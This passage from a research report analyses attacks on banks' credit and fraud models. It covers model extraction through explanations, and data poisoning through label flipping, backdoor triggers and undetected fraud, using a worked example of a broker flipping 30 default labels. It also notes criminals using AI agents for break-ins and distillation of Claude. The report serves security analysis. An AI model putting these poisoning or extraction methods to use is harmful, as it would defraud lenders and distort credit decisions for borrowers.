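The ruling also limits what a company can withhold as a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much to disclose. A lender could presumably use the extraction experiments as evidence, though it would have to explain why a rounded or partial answer wouldn't solve the problem.

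Two newer EU laws add to these duties. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, including its logic and risks. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, where other EU law doesn't already provide one. This right covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, but not systems used to detect financial fraud. The Act also requires the creditworthiness systems to be secure against attack. The right to an explanation was originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since moved to delay the rules for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. Neither law specifically requires counterfactuals.

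### How far the experiments apply to real notices

The reasons in a US notice are often called reason codes, because lenders usually pick them from a standard list. If the invented lender gave high utilisation and high debt as its reasons, in that order, an attacker would learn that the model uses those inputs and perhaps which mattered more. This would help someone who knew nothing about the model, but it would not show where the cutoff is.

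In principle, an attacker could learn more from the order of the reasons if the lender ranks them by how much each adds to the log-odds. The attacker could keep d at 0.8 and vary u until the order changed, which would happen at u = 0.32. That gives the ratio of the two weights. But finding this value would take about ten refused applications, roughly as many as it takes to find a point on the line by using approvals and refusals.

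Magara and colleagues tested explanations that rank inputs by their influence on a prediction, which are similar to reason codes. They compared an attacker who used the ranking to choose which inputs to change with one who chose at random. Across six datasets and five types of model, the ranking made almost no difference on average. Fidelity was 0.16 percentage points lower than with random choices for one popular explanation method and 0.64 points lower for another, both well within the margin of error. None of the datasets concerned lending, the attacker also received probabilities, and there may be better ways to use a ranking. Despite these limitations, the study is the best evidence that reason codes do little to help someone copy a model.

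Exact amounts would reveal much more. Suppose the lender told the applicant with u = 0.3 and d = 0.4 that utilisation had added 0.6 to the log-odds and debt had added 0.32. Dividing each amount by its input gives the weights, 2 and 0.8, from a single refusal.

Rounding a counterfactual offers less protection than one might expect. If the invented lender rounded its thresholds down to the nearest five percentage points, the two boundary points would become (u = 0.25, d = 0) and (u = 0, d = 0.65). If applicants were spread evenly over the graph, a copy based on these points would wrongly refuse about one in six of those the lender approves. But the lender would approve everyone the copy approves, so the rounding would hardly hinder a fraudster who only wants an application that passes.

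The main protection is that the queries are slow and awkward to make. In the experiments, the attacker could submit 250 rows and get 250 answers at once. To get the same information from refusal letters, someone would have to make hundreds of applications in real or invented names, with matching credit files, and might wait up to a month for each explanation. Applying can also lower a person's credit score, as Dissanayake and Dutta note, so the queries could change the inputs the attacker is trying to control.

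A broker or claims firm could avoid most of this work by collecting letters sent to other people. Otto and colleagues point out that if a letter gives the exact nearest counterfactual, it also shows that the lender would refuse anyone whose data are closer to the applicant's than the counterfactual is. The collector would need each applicant's full data, and the lender must not have changed its model since sending the letters.

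The experiments therefore provide little evidence about ordinary US refusal notices, and only somewhat more about European explanations sent one at a time. They are much more relevant to an online tool that lets anyone enter an income and a debt and immediately shows the exact change needed for approval. No law described here requires a lender to offer such a tool.

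## How does poisoned training data change a lending or fraud model?

Training fits a model to its data, including any false records. An attacker usually has to corrupt several per cent of the data to make the model less accurate overall. Changing how the model treats one small group can require altering far fewer records, because the model learns about that group mostly from the group's own records.

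### Four kinds of poisoning

Suppose the invented lender retrains its model on 50,000 past loans, of which 2,000 defaulted. A segment of 1,000 loans went to people who had been in their jobs for less than a year. The lender made these loans under an earlier, looser policy, and 100 of them defaulted. The model has a new input, which is 1 for people in this segment and 0 for everyone else. For simplicity, assume that everyone in the segment has the same utilisation and debt ratio, so the model gives them all a PD of 10%. This is above the 8% cutoff, so the lender refuses applicants in the segment. A dishonest broker who earns commission on such loans wants the lender to approve them.

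The broker's simplest method is label flipping. If an accomplice changes 30 of the segment's 100 recorded defaults to "repaid", the data contain 70 defaults in 1,000 loans, and the retrained model gives the segment a PD of 7%.

The accomplice could instead change other fields in the loan records and leave the outcomes alone. For example, changing the job history on 33 of the segment's defaulted loans would move them out of the segment, leaving 67 defaults in 967 loans, or 6.9%. The lender's total number of recorded defaults would stay at 2,000, whereas label flipping lowers it to 1,970.

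Inserting new records takes more of them than changing existing ones, because each invented "repaid" loan only dilutes the real defaults. The broker would need 429 invented loans to bring the PD down to 7%. The broker also couldn't add these records by sending in honest borrowers, because the lender refuses everyone in the segment.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks an unusual pattern, such as a request for exactly $7,310 over 41 months to buy a boat, and makes sure that training loans with this pattern are marked as repaid. The model learns to treat the pattern as a sign that a loan will be repaid, so anyone who knows the pattern can use it to get approved. Other applicants get the same decisions as before, so the model's performance figures hardly change.

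Researchers call an attack indiscriminate if it aims to lower the model's overall accuracy, and targeted if it aims to change the result for chosen cases. Random label flipping is a typical indiscriminate attack, and it would be useless to the broker. If the broker flipped 5% of the lender's labels at random, about 100 defaults would become repayments, but about 2,400 repayments would become defaults. The recorded default rate would rise from 4% to 8.6%, and the segment's rate would rise from 10% to 14%. The broker would have flipped 2,500 labels instead of 30, and the lender would be less willing to approve the segment. Random flipping might suit someone who wanted to disrupt the lender's business.

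### The attacker's problem

Researchers usually write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker chooses the changes to the data, knowing that the bank will then fit the best model it can to the result:

choose D′ to maximise G(θ′), with cost(D, D′) ≤ B

where θ′ = the θ that minimises L(θ, D′)

Here D is the true data and D′ is the tampered version. The budget B limits the changes, for example to 30 labels. L measures how badly a model with weights θ fits the data, and training finds the weights θ′ that minimize L. G is the attacker's gain, which in an indiscriminate attack is the model's error on the true data. For the broker, G could be the number of people in the segment whom the lender approves.

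The difficulty is that the bank's best model changes with every set of changes the attacker considers. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, get around this for one common case. They assume that the bank's training program penalises large weights, which guarantees that exactly one set of weights fits best. For those weights, the slope of L is zero in every direction. The attacker can therefore replace the inner problem with a set of equations, one for each weight:

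sum over all records of (predicted PD − recorded outcome) × input + 2λ × weight = 0

The recorded outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The same equation explains why 30 flips move the segment's PD from 10% to 7%. The segment input is 0 for every loan outside the segment, so those loans drop out of the sum in that input's equation. If the penalty is negligible, the predicted PDs in the segment must then add up to its number of recorded defaults. With 100 recorded defaults in 1,000 loans, the average PD must be 10%, and with 70 it must be 7%.

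### What 30 labels could cost

Thirty labels make up 0.06% of the lender's data but 30% of the segment's recorded defaults. The broker would need to flip only 20 to bring the PD to exactly 8%, which the lender accepts.

Suppose the lender now makes $100 million of these loans and loses 45% of the balance when a borrower defaults. The model predicts a loss of $100 million × 7% × 45% = $3.15 million. But the borrowers' true default rate is still 10%, so the expected loss is $100 million × 10% × 45% = $4.5 million. If the interest rate covers only the predicted loss, the lender is $1.35 million short and would probably book the shortfall as an ordinary credit loss. Comparing predictions with outcomes might reveal the error, but only after the lender has made the loans.

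The attack depends on the model distinguishing the segment from other loans. If the model had no input for time in a job and grouped these 1,000 loans with 4,000 others with similar finances, the 30 flips would lower the shared PD by only 0.6 percentage points. More detailed models can distinguish smaller groups, so they may be easier to poison this way. A decision tree that puts the segment in its own leaf would predict the leaf's recorded default rate, again 7%. In an ensemble, the effect would depend on how much the model smooths its estimates across groups.

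### Experiments on overall accuracy

Costa and colleagues tested indiscriminate poisoning on eight public datasets, none of them about lending. They trained logistic regressions on 30% of each dataset and inserted rows equal to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the training data. The inserted rows were split evenly between the two labels, and the attacker chose their other values.

Inserting 5% poisoned data cut accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on breast cancer diagnosis, 13 points on detecting forged banknotes and 26 points on spam filtering. The largest drop was 29 points, when 20% was inserted into the banknote data. Computing the attack took less than a second on a laptop processor for most of the datasets.

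Accuracy sometimes understated the harm. On a dataset about American colleges, inserting 15% poisoned data cut accuracy by 18.5 points, but a measure that adjusts for unequal class sizes fell almost to zero, which means the model was hardly better than guessing. Accuracy could also understate the damage to a credit model, because most borrowers repay.

Tree-based models seem to withstand random label errors better. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares several models on images of handwritten digits after flipping between 5% and 20% of the labels. With 20% flipped, logistic regression lost 7 points of accuracy, while a random forest lost at most 0.75 points at any level. A forest combines many trees trained on different samples of the data, so scattered errors tend to cancel out. Thirty labels flipped in the same direction within one segment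 wouldn't cancel out.

Boosted trees, which lenders often prefer, may be more exposed than random forests. Boosting builds trees one after another, and each new tree focuses on the remaining errors. A flipped label looks like one of those errors. But the evidence is mixed. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) found XGBoost slightly more robust than a random forest. It also found that XGBoost and LightGBM, another popular boosting program, were much less robust than a plain gradient boosting model, even though XGBoost and the plain model started with similar accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), XGBoost's average accuracy over 24 datasets fell from 86.2% to 81.4% under one poisoning attack and to 84.0% under another. These losses are moderate, but an average over all cases doesn't show how much an attack affects a particular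 group that the attacker targets.

In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest to spot fraud in a dataset of 1,000,000 insurance claims, then flipped 5% of the labels at random. The share of frauds that the model caught fell from 88% to 47%, and its accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%.

These figures are inconsistent. The paper also reports a false alarm rate of 2.8% for the poisoned model. A model that caught 47% of frauds and wrongly flagged 2.8% of honest claims would be 74.5% accurate only if about 45% of all claims were fraudulent. More than 90% of its alerts would then be correct, but the paper reports 38%. It is also unclear whether Kure and colleagues flipped 5% of all labels or only 5% of the fraud labels. The result is hard to reconcile with how well the random forest withstood label flipping on the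 digit images, so it is weak evidence that random flipping can severely damage a fraud model.

Which labels an attacker flips probably matters more than how many. Zeng and colleagues describe an attack by Gallagher and colleagues on models that predict whether to buy or sell stocks and futures. The attacker calculates how profitable each training example would have been, then flips the labels on the least profitable ones. Flipping 10% of the labels increased trading losses by more than 130%. Someone attacking a lending model could likewise concentrate on the largest loans, or on segments close to the approval cutoff.

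### Experiments on chosen cases

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied how many training labels an attacker must flip to change a model's decision on one particular applicant. The models they studied separate two classes with a straight line, or its equivalent in many dimensions. They prove that finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large dataset, so they calculate a lower and an upper limit instead.

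To find an upper limit on how many labels an attacker would need to flip, researchers add many copies of the applicant to the data, all marked with the result the attacker wants, and train a model. If the model gives the applicant that result, they count the original records it gets wrong, because flipping those labels would make the data agree perfectly with the model. For the lower limit, they split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the answers.

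On images of handwritten digits, the upper limit averaged about 11 labels out of 1,404, or less than 1%. On a loan dataset, it averaged 3,548 out of 11,200, or nearly a third. The loan figure may overstate how hard loan decisions are to change, because it counts every record that the line gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without an attack. Good and bad borrowers overlap so much that any line misclassifies many of them. The lower limit for the loan data averaged 111 labels, so the true minimum could be far below 3,548.

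For comparison, Gupta and colleagues ran an older method, which assumes that the attacker knows the bank's model, on the same loan data. It found no solution for some applicants. For the rest, it needed to flip only 42 labels on average, about 0.4% of the data, but those flips produced the desired decision only 46% of the time, compared with 93% for the larger sets. Flipping a few dozen labels may therefore be enough to change one applicant's result, but not reliably.

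Backdoors have been much more reliable in experiments. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested them on four datasets, including one about loans. They mainly attacked transformers, a type of neural network, but also XGBoost. In one version, the pattern combined the most common values of the three most important inputs, a combination found in no real record. In most tests, poisoning up to 3% of the records made nearly every input with the pattern produce the attacker's result. Attacking XGBoost required poisoning only a very small share of the records, and its accuracy on ordinary records stayed almost the same.

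Pleiter and colleagues also tried an attack that leaves every label correct. The attacker adds the pattern only to records that already have the desired outcome, such as repaid loans. For the neural networks trained on the loan data, this worked about as well as changing the labels but needed about twice as many poisoned records. A lender could therefore end up with a backdoor even if it fully protected its records of which loans defaulted.

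*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) extended the method to inputs that are categories rather than numbers. The researchers designed the pattern on a neural network and then used it against XGBoost, so the attacker did not need to know the target model. One test used 284,807 card payments, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. With 1% of the records poisoned, the pattern made XGBoost return "genuine" 99.87% of the time, or "fraud" 99.93% of the time if the attacker chose that result instead. The model's overall accuracy did not fall.

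The first figure is less impressive than it looks because about 99.8% of the payments were genuine. Unless Tajalli and colleagues measured success only on frauds, a model that let every payment through would score almost as well. The second figure is more convincing, but the attack behind it required about five times as many poisoned records as there were real frauds, and that many extra frauds would be hard to overlook.

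Their experiment on bank marketing data is a better test, because the two classes were almost equal in size. With 1% of the records poisoned, the attack succeeded against XGBoost 94% to 95% of the time. Success also depends on the method and the data. On US census data with 2% of the records poisoned, the earlier attack by Pleiter and colleagues succeeded against XGBoost only 19% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the new one.

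### How undetected fraud becomes training data

A criminal may be able to poison a fraud model without access to the bank's database, by committing frauds that evade the model. If nobody reports these frauds, the bank stores them as genuine payments and uses them in the next training set. The retrained model is then more likely to pass similar payments, which lets the criminal commit more fraud.

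Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, designed a poisoning attack to fit the practical constraints of bank fraud detection. They tested it on two real bank datasets against several detection systems, and it worked even when the attacker knew very little about the target. This is probably the most realistic evidence on poisoning at banks, because the attacker poisons the data through payments rather than by editing stored records.

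*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), by contrast, argues that evasion is a more serious risk than poisoning. Its reasons are that outsiders generally can't access the training data, and that banks process so many transactions every day that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to add enough to matter.

That argument is strong against indiscriminate attacks but weaker against targeted ones. As with the lender's segment, the total number of records matters less than the number that resemble the attacker's. Fifty missed frauds would have little effect among millions of supermarket payments, but they could dominate the data on first-time transfers to a particular kind of foreign account. Victims' complaints are a better protection, because a customer who notices a stolen card payment reports it and the bank corrects the label. Frauds are therefore more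 useful to the attacker if the account holder takes part or the victim never notices.

There is less evidence on money laundering. None of the data-poisoning experiments that Zeng and colleagues describe in detail used money-laundering or lending records. The closest is an attack by Villani and colleagues on programs that sort data into groups, which banks can use to find clusters of suspicious accounts. They tested it on images and text. Zeng and colleagues expect it to work on financial data too, which is plausible but untested. Banks seldom learn for certain whether a transfer was criminal, so a false label may well stay in the data longer than it would for card fraud.

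### Why credit data are different

Loan outcomes take time to arrive, so the hypothetical lender could retrain on the 30 false labels and lend to the segment for a year before it had complete outcomes for even the first new loans. A bank can discover a fraud model's mistakes within days if customers check their statements.

Poisoning is especially hard to correct when it causes a lender to refuse loans. Suppose a customer segment has 1,000 loans and 60 defaults, a rate of 6%. An attacker who changes 30 repayments to defaults raises the recorded rate to 9%, and the lender stops lending to the segment. It then gets no new repayment data from these customers that could contradict the false labels. A rival could take the customers, and the lender might never find out that it had turned away good business.

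When poisoning leads a lender to approve loans it would otherwise reject, accurate records of how those loans perform can eventually correct the error. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 new loans to the broker's segment and 100 of them default. Together with the old records, that makes 170 recorded defaults in 2,000 loans, or 8.5%. The segment's default rate is above the cutoff again, so the lender stops approving loans to it.

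But retraining too early can increase the model's error. Suppose the lender has made 2,000 new loans to the segment and retrains after six months, when only 100 have defaulted. If it counts all the others as repaid, the data contain 170 defaults in 3,000 loans, and the estimated probability of default falls from 7% to 5.7%. The lender might respond by offering these borrowers larger loans. Waiting a full year before labelling each loan avoids this mistake.

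Some lenders estimate how refused applicants would have behaved if approved, and add these estimates to the training data for the next model. If the estimates come from the poisoned model, its error also enters the next one.

An attacker could add a little poisoned data at every retraining. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which a model's error rate was zero after the first round of poisoning, 0.21% after the fifth and 0.73% after the tenth, but 30% after the fifteenth. A bank watching only the error rate would have seen little to worry about for most of that time. However, the experiment used artificial data with two inputs and updated the model in every round, whereas 15 rounds would take 15 years for a credit model updated once a year.

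### What the laboratory attacker can do that a real one can't

Most of these experiments let the attacker change far more records than an outsider could. For the invented lender, inserting 5% means adding 2,500 loans. At $10,000 each, that would be $25 million of lending, and the attacker would have to arrange for each loan to end in the outcome the attack requires. Someone who could write directly to the database would avoid both, but would have little need to add so many records.

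Costa and colleagues let the attacker insert records with any combination of values within each input's range, and acknowledge that some of these records could not exist in reality. A credit file has to be consistent. For instance, a 22-year-old can't have a 30-year-old mortgage. Requiring this consistency would weaken the attack, though the experiments don't show by how much.

Some studies also assume, generously, that the attacker knows the training data. Tajalli and colleagues give the attacker the whole training set, and Gupta and colleagues' attack needs it to work out which labels to flip. A modeller or data supplier might have that much access, but a borrower would not. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) requires even more access because it plants backdoors in models of transaction histories by changing the model's weights or structure, which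 only someone who builds, supplies or stores the model could do.

Using a backdoor can be difficult too, because the attacker has to present the pattern in a real application or payment. A loan applicant can choose the amount and stated purpose, but can't easily control the number of accounts in a credit bureau's file. The public dataset of card payments that Tajalli and colleagues used is an extreme case. Most of its columns are mathematical mixtures of the original fields, to protect customers' privacy, so a criminal at a payment terminal couldn't set them directly.

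The broker's attack needs much less than this. The accomplice must be able to edit a few dozen outcomes and know which segment has a PD slightly above the cutoff. A stolen copy of the model would reveal that segment. None of the experiments described here tested such an attack on lending data, so the expectation that it would work rests on the arithmetic of how models learn from small groups.

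## How would an attacker get in, and has it happened to a bank?

The broker's accomplice could already edit the lender's records, but most attackers would first have to gain access, and what they could do would depend on how they gained it. An outsider who can only submit applications can slowly copy a model but can hardly poison it, while someone with a modeller's password may be able to do both. Confirmed cases at banks are hard to find.

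### Application forms and price-comparison sites

Anyone can apply for a loan, so this route needs no break-in. It is mainly useful for extraction and evasion. In most experiments the attacker chooses every input, but a real applicant supplies only some of them, such as income and the amount requested. The lender takes the rest from the applicant's credit file, so to vary those inputs the attacker needs several people, real or invented, with different files.

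Price-comparison sites speed this up, because many show likely decisions or rates before a formal application. Suppose the invented lender gives quotes through such a site. An attacker enters the details of someone with 10% utilisation and changes only the stated income from one quote to the next. The lender starts refusing when debt payments reach about 44.7% of income. For a second person, with 20% utilisation, refusals start at about 19.7%. Those two points determine the line between approvals and refusals, and finding them takes about 20 quotes and two credit files. A scorecard with more inputs would generally take more files, and a lender that verified incomes before quoting would make the attack much harder.

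Poisoning a credit model this way is hard because an applicant adds a training record only by taking out a loan and then repaying it or defaulting. A fraud model is easier to poison because every payment adds a record.

### Partner interfaces

A lender's partners, such as brokers, car dealers and shops that offer credit, often send it applications through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A busy partner can submit hundreds of applications without looking unusual, and may receive more than the customer sees, such as a score. A dishonest partner, or a thief with a partner's login, could use these answers to copy the lender's model.

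According to MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, researchers noticed that an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint left its model's scores in the technical headers of emails. They sent many emails, collected the scores and trained a copy of the model, which helped them write emails that got past the real filter. A lender would make the same mistake if its interface returned the probability of default (PD) in a field that brokers normally ignore.

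### Insiders and data suppliers

In WatersTechnology's *Data Poisoning*, Gary Yiu, head of IT audit at Bank of China (Hong Kong), warns that malicious users can insert false training data and that banks need to monitor the people who make their models. Collections staff and fraud investigators also pose a risk, because they record outcomes and could flip labels without technical skill. A modeller could also copy the model file and leave with it.

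Credit bureaus and data vendors supply many lenders, so false records in their data could enter several banks' models at once. Suppliers normally don't see the models' outputs, so this route suits poisoning better than extraction. A borrower with a falsified credit file benefits immediately by getting a loan, and any effect on the next model may be accidental.

A bank can also check one version of the data and train on another. ATLAS describes an exercise with large datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Some addresses had expired, so an attacker could buy them and replace the content after the compilers had collected it. The researchers found this practical for ten popular datasets. Banks don't normally train credit models on web pages, but a bank that inspects a vendor's sample and then trains on a later delivery has a similar problem.

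### Vendor models and shared training

A vendor that supplies a finished model, or an intruder at that vendor, could plant a backdoor in it. A fraudster may also gain more from copying a vendor's model than from copying a single bank's, because the copy could help against every lender that uses the vendor's model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the maker of the Claude language models, describes criminals who used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into an online software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They wanted data to sell or use for extortion, but similar access to a model supplier could let someone alter what its customers receive.

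Attackers can also get in through free software. ATLAS records that in December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning program. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's test version on Linux computers could receive the malicious package. It copied system information and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, which on a modeller's computer might include training data or a model.

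Federated learning, in which several banks train one model without showing each other their customers' records, creates a different risk. Each bank trains on its own data and sends the resulting weights to a coordinator, who averages them and returns the result for another round. Suppose ten banks train the invented lender's model together, and nine report a weight of 2 on utilisation. If the tenth reports −8, the average falls to 1, half what it should be. A coordinator would probably notice such an extreme figure, but might miss a small distortion repeated over many rounds, because nobody else can inspect the tenth bank's records. Each bank also has a copy of the model, so an intruder at any one of them could steal it.

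### The platforms where banks build and store models

Modellers often work on online platforms that hold both training data and finished models. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson of X-Force Red, an IBM team that tests security by simulating attacks, examined three of these platforms: Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI and BigML. They assumed that the attacker had already stolen a user's login, for example by deceiving a data scientist, and showed that the attacker could then steal models and training data and poison datasets.

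An attacker who steals the stored model file doesn't need to query the model. Tramèr and colleagues needed at least 1,150 queries to copy a credit model on the BigML service, but an attacker with the owner's access key could download it. The download is an exact copy even if the model is a large ensemble, and whether the lender gives applicants exact probabilities or only a yes or no.

Hawkins and Thompson found a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms, which suggests that a bank might not notice when attackers obtain such logins. Their work doesn't show how often attackers do so.

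ATLAS describes an exercise in which Microsoft's own testers carried out a similar attack from start to finish. They entered the company's network with a valid account, found a model and its training data, and copied both by ordinary means. They then used the stolen model to design misleading inputs, which also fooled the live service.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need a login. Trend Micro, a security company, found 1,453 AI models in more than 8,000 exposed registries, which are online stores of packaged software. Outsiders could change the contents of about 70% of the registries. ATLAS records a real incident in which intruders spent at least seven months exploiting exposed installations of Ray, a program for running AI work across many computers. Ray does not require a login by default. Neither finding is specific to banks.

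A bank that includes a model in its phone app gives a copy of the model to everyone who downloads the app. Researchers at Microsoft extracted models from Android apps and found 54 apps in which an attacker could plant a backdoor, including some for financial services. Credit models usually run on the lender's own systems or in the cloud, so this risk is greater for models that recognise faces or documents.

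### What the public record contains

ATLAS labels its cases as incidents or exercises. Of the 27 cases numbered 7 to 33, 20 are exercises and seven are incidents. None of them involves the extraction or poisoning of a bank's credit or fraud model.

The clearest real poisoning among these cases is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, users deliberately fed it abusive language until it produced similar language, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Sources can disagree on whether a case was a real attack. Trend Micro describes its study of exposed registries as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack", but ATLAS classes it as an exercise by Trend Micro's own researchers.

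The catalogue is also small. According to Trend Micro, it had accepted only 31 studies since 2020 by the time the company added its own. Court records, enforcement actions and the separate AI Incident Database may contain cases that nobody has submitted to ATLAS, so the lack of a bank among the ATLAS cases doesn't prove that no bank has suffered such an attack.

Cases of evasion, in which a fraudster merely fools a model, are easier to find. ATLAS describes a man who filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California in 2020 and 2021. He made fake driving licences from stolen identities and photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the same wigs in the selfies that the identity-checking company ID.me compared with the licences. He received at least $3.4 million and later went to prison. MITRE reports a second case, in which an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system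 caused losses of over $77 million.

The methods behind such frauds could still help an attacker who needs hundreds of applicants to copy a credit model, because they make false identities cheaper. ATLAS also includes ProKYC, a tool that criminals can buy to create fake identity documents and matching selfie videos for opening accounts at financial firms.

In 2020, the European Banking Authority (EBA) said that attacks on banks' models were rarely seen because most of the models weren't connected to the internet. This explanation probably still holds for the models banks use to calculate capital, whose estimates borrowers don't normally see. It is weaker for consumer lending, where a model on a closed network can still return results to the public through an online form. The European Central Bank (ECB) has found that banks often process small retail loans automatically and commonly host models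 with cloud companies. Keeping a model off the internet also doesn't protect it from insiders or false records.

### How well prepared are organisations?

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft and found that nearly nine in ten lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The introduction gives the count as 25 of 28, which is sometimes taken to mean that those 25 had no protection. The detailed results give 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not answer the question satisfactorily.

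Ten of the 28 organisations said that poisoning would affect them most, and six chose model stealing. Each could choose only one answer, but the answers add up to 29, so the counts contain a small error. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One respondent that rented its machine-learning tools expected the supplier to make them robust.

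Only two of the 28 organisations were banks, and the survey is nearly seven years old, so it is weak evidence of how well banks protect their models now. More recently, the ECB found that few banks effectively applied their data-management standards and adapted them to AI, which suggests that some weaknesses remain, at least in defences against poisoning.

### The copying of language models

There is much more evidence of extraction from companies that sell access to language models, the systems behind chatbots. The method is distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Developers commonly distill their own models, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is a form of extraction.

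Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced the accounts partly through internet addresses and other technical records. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

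In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, the number of queries attributed to Alibaba had reached 151 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot that month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

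In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) support the general claim, naming six companies and dating the copying back to at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies used resellers to get around geographic restrictions, and saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a widely adopted technique and says Anthropic's accusations are meant to hold back China's progress. He mainly objects to calling the practice illegitimate, which does little to rebut the evidence that large-scale copying took place.

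Copying a bank's credit model differs from copying a chatbot like Claude. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, and each answer can be thousands of words long. An ordinary applicant can't send a lender 670 applications without attracting attention, and most of the answers would be a single decision. Even a partial copy of Claude would be useful to the companies accused of copying it, because they wanted broad skills such as coding, but a fraudster needs to know what one particular lender will approve.

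Credit models are much smaller than the AI companies' models. Aïvodji and colleagues needed only 250 queries with counterfactual explanations to copy one with about 98% fidelity. Anthropic identifies distillation partly by its huge volume and repetitive requests, but a few hundred loan quotes spread over several weeks might not stand out. The closest equivalent to the AI companies is probably a vendor that sells credit scores through a paid interface.

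### Are attacks on banks rare, or do banks miss them?

Criminals have simpler ways to make money than copying or poisoning a bank's model. The man in the wigs didn't need to know how ID.me's model worked. In the break-ins that Anthropic describes, the intruders typically went straight to databases for customer data. One security analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that the main threats were phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

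ATLAS also records a real attack on a phishing detector. People running fake websites made simple changes to company logos and fooled the model that looked for imitation brands, though other parts of the system still caught the sites. The attackers apparently didn't need a copy of the model or any advanced mathematics.

But banks could easily miss an attack. Extraction doesn't change the original model, and losses from poisoning can look like ordinary bad loans. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly couldn't detect or respond to attacks on machine learning. MITRE also describes how teams within financial firms use different methods and language to deal with fraud, which makes it hard to connect the signs of an attack.

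Banks may also report attacks privately, since publishing them could embarrass the bank and help other attackers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a research group within MITRE, set up a system for collecting AI incidents with partners that included Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Standard Chartered and FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing body. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) also listed Lloyds and National Australia Bank among the contributors to ATLAS. The banks' involvement shows that they take the threat seriously, but not that they have been attacked.

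Large-scale copying of banks' models through loan applications is probably rare, because it takes a lot of work and fraudsters have easier options. It is harder to be confident that insiders rarely change a few dozen labels, since a bank could mistake the changes for clerical errors. Theft of model files may also be more common than recorded. If an intruder takes a credit model along with a million customer records, the bank will probably report a data breach and may not mention the model.

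## Which checks and defences work, and what do they cost?

Careful record-keeping probably protects a lender against poisoning better than most of the special techniques researchers have proposed. Extraction is harder to stop, because a lender has to answer applicants, and they can learn something about the model from every answer. Few researchers have tested defences on lending data, so several estimates here are calculations based on the invented lender.

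### What banks already check

In hold-out testing, a bank sets aside part of its data, trains the model on the rest and tests its predictions on the records it set aside. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training records. It does little to detect poisoning, because the set-aside records come from the same tampered data.

The accomplice changed 30 of a segment's 100 recorded defaults to "repaid", which lowered the model's predicted probability of default for the segment's 1,000 loans from 10% to 7%. If the lender sets aside a random fifth of its loans to test the model, about 200 will come from this segment, with about 14 recorded defaults. That 7% default rate matches the model's prediction, although about 20 of those borrowers actually defaulted.

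FinRegLab makes a similar point about processing mistakes, which are harder to notice if they happen before the bank splits its data. It considers a test on loans from a later period the best way to find out whether a model has memorised its data. That test might not help here either, because the lender stopped lending to this segment and a later period would contain hardly any of these loans.

Banks also monitor whether the data are changing. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts an input into bands and compares the share of people in each band then and now:

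PSI = sum over bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

A common rule of thumb treats a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 as stable. Label flipping doesn't change the inputs, so the PSI of every input is zero. The lender could instead calculate the PSI of a segment's recorded outcomes, but a fall in the default rate from 10% to 7% gives a PSI of only 0.012, which would still count as stable.

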